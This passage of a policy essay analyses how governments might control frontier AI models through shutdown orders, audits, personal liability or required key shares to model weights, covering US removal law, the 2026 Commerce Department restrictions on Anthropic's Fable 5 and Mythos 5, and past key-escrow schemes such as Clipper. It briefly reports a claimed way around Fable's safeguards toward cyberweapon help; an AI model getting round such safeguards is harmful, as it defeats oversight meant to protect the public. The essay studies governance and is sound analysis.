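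Anthropic (2026) set out possible protections in a framework published alongside his essay. The agency could not act on its own opinion of a model. It would need one of four findings:

- the lab had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or not qualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the lab's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

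Even then, the agency might have to sue to get a remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse if a court did not uphold it. The agency would also have to apply the same standards to equally capable models, which addresses the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic in June.

Anthropic offers these as options for lawmakers to combine. The law would regulate Anthropic, so the company has an interest in a restrained agency. But a lab could choose a lenient evaluator, and a favourable finding would leave such an agency with little to act on. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and paying them from a common fund.

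Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would give the job to an industry body instead. His model is Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, funded by the firms it oversees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most of the board would be independent of the industry. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

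In July the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design a regulator that would answer to the SEC, though the President had not yet reviewed the plan. The SEC is an unusual choice to oversee AI safety, but Fortune (2026) notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Putting the body under another department would probably take a new law. In September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors.

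Voluntary rules don't constrain a leader who wants to ignore them. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes this criticism of the June executive order, which includes no power over a lab that is reckless or stops cooperating.

Two other plans would require testing without letting government delay block a release indefinitely. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a lab would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the lab could release the model. OpenAI has also proposed a mandatory federal evaluation, but Khan (2026)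 notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluator could not block a release and that a lab could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. By contrast, a model that required a key share would stay locked until the holder of that share acted.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act already grants several of these powers. Under Articles 91 to 93, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can then ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,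 under Article 101.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, about what the American bill's daily fines would total in a month. The Commission holds no key and cannot switch a model off. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's powers are weakest over models that a lab keeps to itself.

### An order and a share compared

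The table compares a shutdown order with a required key share that governs both loading and moving the weights.

| | Shutdown order | Required key share |
|---|---|---|
| If the company disobeys | The model keeps running while officials inspect, fine and sue | The model cannot load, unless the lab has a readable copy |
| Before or after harm | Usually after an incident or a failed test | Before each loading or move |
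| Secret movement of weights | Officials can punish it if they find out | Copies are useless without consent |
| Record | A written order and the reasons for it | Requests and answers, if the law requires a log |
| What an abusive official gains | Power to halt or restrict a model, with a stated reason | Power to halt a model by doing nothing, and to help decrypt it |

A shutdown order relies on the lab's leaders to carry it out, and supporters of key shares doubt that they would. Anthropic's leaders did in June, when officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down two models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. But they had a business to protect and could expect to get the models back. An executive preparing to take over the state would have less reason to care about fines. He could also appear to obey by ending the public service while running a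 copy of the model inside the company. Inspectors might catch him if they knew where all his machines were.

When a model is already running, a shutdown order can stop it sooner than withholding a key share. If key permissions last 30 days and the danger appears at a random moment, officials would wait 15 days on average for the current permission to expire, while an order could take effect within hours if the lab cooperated. An order also works on weights that the lab never encrypted.

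Shutdown orders and release rules do little about what a lab does in private. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, makes a similar objection to Amodei's essay in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. He argues that the danger comes from developing powerful AI and that restricting deployment will not prevent it. A key share avoids this weakness only if it is also required to load the model inside the lab.

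A government key share is most clearly useful against a lab that secretly moves its weights. Anthropic's framework would require labs to report unauthorised copying of weights within 15 days, but that would not cover a copy authorised by the chief executive. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the weights, so a defiant executive would still have the whole file and could move it. Congress could require the company to encrypt the preserved weights with a divided key, so that nobody could restart the model without the government's consent.

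Shutdown orders and keys would also leave different records. The department would have to give Congress its reasons for an order, and the company could challenge the order in court. But if officials saw a danger and did nothing, there would be no order to examine. A log of key requests would include both approvals and refusals, so legislators could see when officials had been too lenient with a lab. The public might learn little from either record, since the AI Kill Switch Act exempts companies' confidential submissions from disclosure.

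An order would be harder for an official to misuse than a key share, though the bill leaves room for abuse. AI systems often behave in ways their developers did not intend, so an official looking for a covered incident could probably find one. The official could then order the company to suspend an account that the department had identified as likely to break the law or the system's terms of service. The action must be proportionate to the incident, but a court might take months to decide whether it was. A hostile administration could use this power to cut off a political opponent, though it would have to put the order in writing.

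A government could not use a shutdown order to obtain the model. Orders also would not give officials a chance to bargain every month, as short-term key permissions would. These are strong reasons to prefer orders if the government is the greater threat.

### Whether audits and personal liability would be enough

Supporters of orders can answer that officials don't need to control the weights if they can find out what a lab's leaders are doing and punish them personally. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that outside audits and legal liability were both necessary. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, including unreleased ones. She would not tie the assessments to releases, because labs want to launch quickly and would press the testers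 to hurry.

Quarterly audits would cover the private use that the AI Kill Switch Act misses. If a secret project began at a random time, an auditor would visit about six weeks later on average. If each audit had an independent 50% chance of noticing the project, it would go unnoticed through four audits about 6% of the time. But an executive who fooled one auditor would probably fool the next in the same way, so the true chance of that would be higher.

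The auditors would also need to look beyond what the lab chose to show them. Khan notes that the annual audits OpenAI proposes would test whether a lab had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public reports were complete. A lab could pass the audit while leaving a model out of its reports. Auditors could look for a missing model by comparing the computing power a lab bought with the work it declared, and by interviewing employees without their managers present.

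Most of these proposals are weaker on personal liability. Anthropic would require each lab to name the officer primarily accountable for its safety framework, and would ban intentionally false statements about compliance. Its proposed penalties scale with a company's global revenue, but it does not propose prison for executives. American law goes further for company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Congress could require a similar certificate listing every copy of a frontier model's weights and everyone with unrestricted access to them.

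An executive who expected to control the courts would not fear prison. But he would need engineers to copy the weights, hide the computing work and deceive the auditors, and they might be afraid to help because each would risk prison if the plan failed. A single employee could stop the plan by telling an auditor about it. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who reported such a plan, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such protection. A separate whistleblower bill that Lieu supports has been in another House committee since May 2025, and the committee has not met to amend and vote on it.

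Audits and liability work best while a lab's leaders still need many people's help. They probably still do in 2026, so the case for a government key share is weaker now than the coup scenarios suggest. It would grow stronger if AI systems took over the work of the lab's engineers. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than he proposes.

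## Could a regulator with a share refuse the President?

A required share limits a president only if the official who holds it can refuse his order. If he can dismiss that official and appoint someone who agrees, he controls the share in practice. The Supreme Court settled much of the law on such dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Commerce Department was still restricting two of Anthropic's models at the time, and how officials imposed and lifted those restrictions is the best recent evidence of how they might use a share.

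### Who can dismiss a regulator

The American Constitution has rules for appointing senior officials but, apart from impeachment, none for dismissing them. In 1926 the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later it made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the three reasons the law allowed. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so Congress could limit the President's power to dismiss its members.

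Congress gave members of dozens of other commissions the same protection from removal. The Supreme Court began to narrow this exception to the President's removal power in 2010. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it refused to apply the exception to an agency with a single director, limiting it to boards of several experts without much executive power.

The Supreme Court ended the exception in Rebecca Slaughter's case. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed her and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic members, saying that keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. Fifteen months after the dismissal, it ruled against her, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power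 to one person so that voters know whom to blame, and that officials who use that power must answer to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The majority did not fully define executive power, but it gave three clear examples from the FTC's work: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will.

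A commission with a key share would almost certainly be in the same position, because each time it consented or refused, it would be applying an act of Congress to a private company. The Supreme Court has suggested that a body that only investigates and informs Congress might not exercise executive power. Congress could perhaps protect the members of such a body from removal and have them keep the log of key requests, but they could not refuse a request.

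### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve, which is the American central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over an accusation of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices left in place an order keeping her in office because she had not received proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. They also held that Congress may limit the President's power to dismiss the governors, who serve fourteen-year terms. They treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to the first American central banks, which were free of presidential control.

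Congress might give the Federal Reserve the share because of its independence, but that independence might not cover the new role. In a footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and custody of AI weights has very little to do with monetary policy. An AI regulator also has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter's case, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. A future Court might find that distinction hard to defend, but it could end the Federal Reserve's protection instead of extending it to other agencies.

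The Court also left open whether Congress can protect from removal the judges of specialised courts it creates, such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. Such a court could hold a share, and its judges could learn the technology. But the majority treated an agency's decisions in cases against companies as executive power, and the dissenters doubted that the majority's reasoning could exempt these courts.

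The other question is whether lower-ranking officials, appointed by a department head, can keep their protection from dismissal. This matters for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Even if Congress protected CAISI's director from dismissal, the Secretary of Commerce would supervise the director's work, and the President can dismiss the Secretary.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the President can replace its director at any time. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from the post in April 2025 without giving a public reason. Of the holders considered so far, a federal judge with life tenure is the only one the President clearly cannot dismiss.

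### What a refusal could still achieve

Congress can still make a commission slow to obey the President. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree. Suppose again that a commission has five members, at most three from the President's party, and that any four can rebuild the public share from their pieces. If the President dismisses the two members from outside his party, only three pieces are left, and the commission cannot consent to anything until it has a new member.

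The President could not fill the seats with acting officials, because the law on temporary appointments excludes commissions of this kind. He would need the Senate to confirm someone, or to be in recess long enough for him to appoint someone without its approval.

This rule would stop a president who wanted the commission to approve an improper use of a model, but not one who wanted to hurt a lab. The two dismissals would also prevent the lab from loading its model, without the President having to refuse anything himself.

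Congress would also have to decide what happens to a dismissed member's piece. If only she knows the number, her successor cannot use it, and the three remaining members cannot make him a new one because that takes four existing pieces. The commission could lose its share for good. If she could still contribute her piece after her dismissal, she would be using a public power that should have ended with her job. Congress would probably have to attach each piece to the office by storing it in a device that passes to the successor, so the President's new appointee would have a working piece on the first day.

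The law gives a regulator more room to help a lab against the President than to keep a model from him. If he wants a model decrypted and she refuses, she can delay him only until her replacement agrees. But if he orders her to withhold consent and she contributes her share anyway, the lab can load the model, which will keep running until the permission expires.

A refusal may also fail even when it is legally correct. If Congress had set conditions for consent and the President ordered an official to ignore them, she would have a duty to refuse, but he could dismiss her without giving a reason. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the White House. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept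 a new prosecutor within two weeks, so the refusals did make a difference. A similar outcry could not undo the decryption of model weights, because the government could not recall the decrypted copy.

Congress has tried to slow dismissals before. It requires the President to give it 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a department from inside. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

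A delay built into the key system would be harder to ignore. The enclave could reject a new holder's piece for the first 30 days and notify both parties in Congress when the holder changed. The President could still dismiss the holder, but the replacement could not decrypt anything until legislators and the courts had a month to react. Routine staff changes would cause the same delay, so the software would have to let models the previous holder had approved keep running.

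### From the Pentagon dispute to the June letter

In 2026 the executive branch controlled access to frontier models several times without holding a key. The first dispute began in February over a contract for Anthropic to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

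Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the talks failed and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation is normally for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Rozenshtein considers the attempt legally dubious. Anthropic sued, and in August the administration was still fighting in the federal courts to apply the designation.

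In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and the administration began working on a policy for such models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for labs. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered", after consulting other officials.

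The order requires protection for the confidential information of labs that give the government early access, but it does not mention handing over weights. The test concerns only hacking, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing weapons or planning a coup would not be covered unless it could also hack.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. But the order also leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still use export law against a model. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that had relied on section 3(c) could not sue over it.

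Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company now needs an export licence for a named item. It applied to Fable 5, released to the public a few days before, and to Mythos 5, a similar model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and barred access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

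The two sides disagreed about what had prompted it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

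Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method was to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company also said the American government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

### From the letter to the unpublished framework

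Anthropic's executives spent the next two weeks negotiating with Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, and other officials. On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick said he was satisfied that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a smaller one. OpenAI said it had shared the partner companies' names with the government, while Ghaffary and Eastland report that the administration had approved them. On 8 July, twelve days after the launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

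The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and the company began restoring access the next day. In a letter to Anthropic, Lutnick said the company had promised to deal with security risks in the two models and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future ones. He also said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an order disclaiming any requirement for approval.

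In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but a letter like this does not need their formal agreement. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

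Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order. A lab could reasonably conclude that joining the voluntary framework was safer than refusing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

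Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework about when the order's 60 days ran out, but it remained secret. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details, and in mid-October Conner noted that nobody outside could tell whether the framework stopped labs from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, it could conflict with any plan to give allies a key share.

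The voluntary safety accord and the Super Intelligence Force, which followed in the autumn, were not based on a new statute either. The force is headed by the director of national intelligence, whom the President can also dismiss at will.

### Power without standards, or a problem that officials fixed

Critics can read this record as a warning about any discretionary power over models. Officials stopped two commercial products within hours, in a letter that did not explain the danger. They acted under no published standard and without the formal agreement of any other department, and they also kept the later framework secret. Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the controls and wrote that they proved he had been right to throw the company out.

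Other facts support the administration. Amazon, which may have given the warning, had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose from a long suspension. The department eased the controls in two steps after discussing safeguards with the company, and it lifted them while Anthropic was still suing the Defense Department. An administration that mainly wanted to punish the company could have required it to drop the lawsuit first. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so Anthropic was not the only lab they slowed down.

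Officials did not treat the two companies equally, though. OpenAI received a request before launch and kept serving some customers, while Anthropic received a legal order and had to withdraw a public product. The difference may reflect timing as much as favour. Officials learned of Anthropic's problem after the release, when they could contain it only by interrupting a service people were using.

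Knowing whether Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards or only promised to cooperate would help to decide between these explanations. A technical repair that closed the gap would support the administration's explanation. If the model returned largely unchanged and Anthropic only added a promise about future models, the department had used an emergency to gain influence over later releases. CAISI's test results could show which happened, but the government has not published them.

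The two accounts are partly compatible, since officials may have faced a real risk and still handled it without standards. There is strong evidence, including Kessler's own testimony, that they had no published standard. The evidence that they meant to punish Anthropic is weaker and consists mainly of the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon and Hegseth's remarks.

### What June shows about a key share

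The government did not need a share to stop Fable 5. Anthropic disagreed with the letter but obeyed it. A share adds little to the power officials already have over a lab that complies.

Withholding a share might even have been slower than sending the letter. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 earlier in June. If officials had consented at launch to 30 days of use, that permission would have lasted into July, after the dispute was over, so they would have sent the letter anyway.

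The episode is more informative about who would control a share. If CAISI had held one in June, Lutnick would have decided whether to consent. CAISI's staff had assessed the risk, but the letter came from Lutnick, who supervises them. If the NSA had held the share, its director would have answered to Hegseth. An independent commission might have asked for evidence first, or consented while Anthropic repaired the problem. But the Court confirmed that June that the President could dismiss members of such commissions, and the White House had already dismissed dozens of officials from them.

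Placing the share in a second department would have helped only if the law required both departments to agree. Kessler's testimony shows how easily such a requirement can be bypassed. Three other departments normally review export licences, but the Commerce Department avoided them by using a letter. A law that divided a share between agencies would need to ban emergency procedures that let one agency act for the rest, or at least make their effects expire within days.

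Nobody held a key in June, so several questions remain open. Officials restricted access to Anthropic's models but are not known to have demanded the weights, so the June events are no evidence of whether officials would use a share to help decrypt a model for themselves. The events also don't show how executives would behave if they were using a model in secret.

The events of June also did not test whether a regulator would refuse the President. No official is publicly known to have opposed the letter, and many may have agreed with it. The FTC dismissals were not a test either, because Trump cited his priorities, not a refused order. The first test might come when a president tells a key holder to consent to something improper. A holder who had to decide alone and immediately would probably lose. If a successor had to wait 30 days for a working share, the holder's refusal might give Congress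 and the courts time to intervene.

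## How governments have held keys before

Governments have held keys to telephones, nuclear weapons and the internet's list of domain names. Their record gives some evidence about whether a regulator would guard a key share well and stay within its limits. Some of these arrangements let officials reach what the key protected without the owner's help, while others let them only withhold approval. Most of the serious trouble came from systems that let someone act without the owner.

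### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls too strongly for anyone to tap them. The US government worried that criminals would use it, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, whose encryption government agents could unlock. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that officials persuaded AT&T to use the new chip and promised to buy many of the devices.

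The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy in two pieces. In February 1994 the Department of Justice (1994) announced that the standards institute NIST would hold one piece and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division the other. To rebuild the key, a device compared the pieces bit by bit and wrote a 1 wherever they differed. For example, if NIST held 0110 and the Treasury held 1011, the key was 1101. Neither piece alone revealed anything about the key.

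When two Clipper telephones connected, the chips agreed on a new key for that call. Each then sent an "access field", which contained the call's key, encrypted under the chip's own key, and the chip's serial number. An agent who wanted to listen had to go through several steps:

1. The agent obtained legal authority for a wiretap, recorded the call and read the serial number with a special device.
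2. The agent's organisation certified to NIST and the Treasury that it had this authority, and gave the docket number or similar reference, the end date and the serial number.
3. NIST and the Treasury each sent their piece.
4. The device combined the pieces, recovered the call's key and decrypted the conversation.

NIST and the Treasury had no real say in whether to release their pieces of the key. The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) required each to release its piece on receiving the certificate. The procedures did not require the agent to send the agencies the court order, and a government lawyer could confirm the certificate afterwards. The key was split 2-of-2, so either agency could in theory have blocked access by withholding its piece, but both answered to the President and had instructions to comply with any request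 in the proper form.

The telephone's owner held no part of her key and, as the law professor Michael Froomkin points out, could not get it back even if she needed it. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) also explains that releasing a chip's key exposed far more than one call, because an agent who had the key could technically decrypt every later call on that telephone. The procedures required the agent's ability to decrypt to end with the wiretap, and the Justice Department had to check that it did. But a defendant could not have evidence thrown out on the grounds that officials had broken these rules.

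Congress had not authorised the scheme. Officials treated the rules for releasing keys as internal procedures and issued them without public consultation. Froomkin notes that officials could therefore change the rules at any time, perhaps without telling anyone. A victim of an illegal wiretap could sue the person who listened, but apparently not an agency that had carelessly handed over its piece of the key.

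NIST acknowledged that the "vast majority" of public comments on the standard were negative, though it attributed many of them to misunderstanding. According to the Federal Register notice, 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal organisations complained that the government had not published the system's details when it proposed the standard. Commenters also complained that the government had not named the key holders and that the operating procedures were unclear. NIST later told the Senate that officials were considering key holders outside the Cabinet departments.

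In 1994 Blaze found that a user could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access. The receiving chip checked the access field before decrypting a call, but the check was so weak that a user could generate a false field that passed. An agent tapping the call would then have read a meaningless serial number, so NIST and the Treasury could not have supplied the right key pieces. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective. A regulator holding a share of a model's key would have a similar weakness, because its control would depend on equipment in the lab's buildings.

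AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip, and the device cost more than $1,000. Clipper's sister chip did better with the Defense Department, which adopted it for a messaging system with a projected two million users. An employer has good reason to keep a spare key to its own encrypted messages, but the public had little incentive to buy a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt.

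The administration later proposed that private companies hold the spare keys, then gave up by the end of the decade. According to the official wiretap report for 2010, which Blaze cites, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could often get the same information from the computers at either end of the communication.

So few people used Clipper that it provides little evidence of how safely NIST and the Treasury would have kept the keys. Its release rule is more informative. If a law similarly required an AI regulator to contribute its share whenever another agency certified its own authority, the regulator could not act as a check on that agency, however well it guarded the share.

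### Why cryptographers opposed spare keys

Until 1998 the Clinton administration promoted strong encryption only if someone held a spare key for the police, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In response, eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Abelson, Anderson and Blaze, argued in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1997, reissued 1998) that any such system creates a new way to reach the protected data. They warned that it also gathers valuable keys in one place, where a thief can steal them or an insider can misuse them for money, out of conviction or under blackmail.

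Splitting the keys would reduce these risks, but Abelson and colleagues calculated that dividing a key in half would at least double the cost of the organisations holding it. The police would still end up with a complete key, which someone could steal from them.

The report based much of its case on police demands for fast access to all encryption, at any hour and without the owner's knowledge. The United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might ask for keys, and the report projected hundreds of billions of keys to individual calls, files and messages by 2000. It accepted that a small key recovery system was not difficult to design.

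A system of key shares for model weights would be small. If, for illustration, each organisation that can make requests has a one in 10,000 chance each year of sending a fraudulent one that succeeds, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 82% with 17,000 organisations and about 0.1% with ten labs. The lab would also know about every request, because it would either make the request itself or have to contribute its own share. Covert access removed that protection, which the report called the first line of defence against misuse.

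The objection about insiders still applies. An official with a share of a frontier model's key would be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service than a clerk who held Clipper keys, because a stolen key to the weights could give a thief the whole model, while a Clipper key exposed only one telephone.

The same eleven and four others returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when American and British officials wanted access to encrypted messages and phones. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues observed that security engineers would normally keep such a valuable key offline or split it among several holders, but that the police wanted access too quickly for either. A regulator that answers requests in days could do both. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, quotes the report's advice that legislators should reject any return to the policy of the 1990s unless its supporters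 offer a concrete technical design and answer detailed questions about it. By that standard, it is too early for a law requiring every lab to give the government a key share to its model weights, because nobody has built a prototype.

### Wiretap systems and Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 gave officials access to telephone calls without giving them a key. It requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the companies can carry out wiretaps. Officials need a court order or other lawful authority, and a company employee must switch on the tap, so officials cannot act alone. The company cannot refuse a valid order.

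In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese state-backed hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. According to the newspaper, as summarised in Nextgov/FCW's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024), the hackers may have spent months inside the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reported that they had used those systems to get into the networks.

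These are different claims, and only the second would mean that the 1994 law gave the hackers their way in. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) was more cautious, noting that neither the hackers' methods nor the systems they targeted were public. In November 2024, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the hackers copied some information that officials had requested under court orders. That is good evidence that the hackers reached material from wiretap requests, but not that they entered through the wiretap systems.

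In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used wiretap software in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred mobile phones, including the prime minister's. They had no court order, and because they controlled the software that carried out the taps, they didn't need an employee to switch them on.

The equivalent danger for weights is that an intruder could take control of the machine where the holders combine their shares or the model runs, and then ignore the rule that several people must consent. The comparison is imperfect, because telephone companies need a wiretap system that works on any line at short notice, while a lab could run its strongest model at one or two closely guarded sites.

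### How well agencies keep their own secrets

The FBI's recent record is discouraging. *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas et al., March 2026) reports a suspected intrusion into a network the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and intelligence surveillance warrants. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) describes what appears to be the same intrusion. The FBI noticed it on 17 February, traced it to an outside vendor and later classed it as a "major incident", which required it to notify Congress. The system held records of whom suspects had called and personal details from investigations. Officials reportedly suspected China.

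In September the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed another theft from the FBI. The data showed which employees worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*). In November the bureau began investigating an apparent hack of its national criminal justice database (Associated Press, 2026, *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database*). Police across the country use the database to trace wanted people and stolen property. President Trump acknowledged the hack two days later, though its extent was still unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*).

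These systems are a poor guide to how safely the FBI could keep a key share. Many people have to search a police database every day, so it has to be connected to their computers. A share is a short number that officials might use a few times a month, and they could keep it in an offline device in a safe. But stolen staff records could help a spy work out whom to bribe or threaten, even if the share is kept offline.

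Two agencies can also lose their secrets to one attacker. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software and used it to break into many organisations. American officials blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers read email at the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which had each held half of every Clipper key. If both had still held those halves on connected networks, splitting the keys might have given little protection. Departments holding separate shares therefore also need different equipment and suppliers for their risks to be anywhere near independent.

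The NSA is not a perfectly safe choice either. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and in 2017 other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA could not recall the tools, just as a lab could not recall leaked weights.

### Britain's order to Apple

Some governments can demand access without holding any key. According to press reports in February 2025, the British government had secretly ordered Apple the previous month to provide access to encrypted backups of users worldwide. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the backups or hand over the keys.

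The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to issue such orders if a judicial commissioner, a senior serving or retired judge, approves. A company that receives one is not allowed to reveal it. Apple could not have complied without changing how the protection worked. Instead, it stopped offering the setting in Britain in February 2025 and appealed to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

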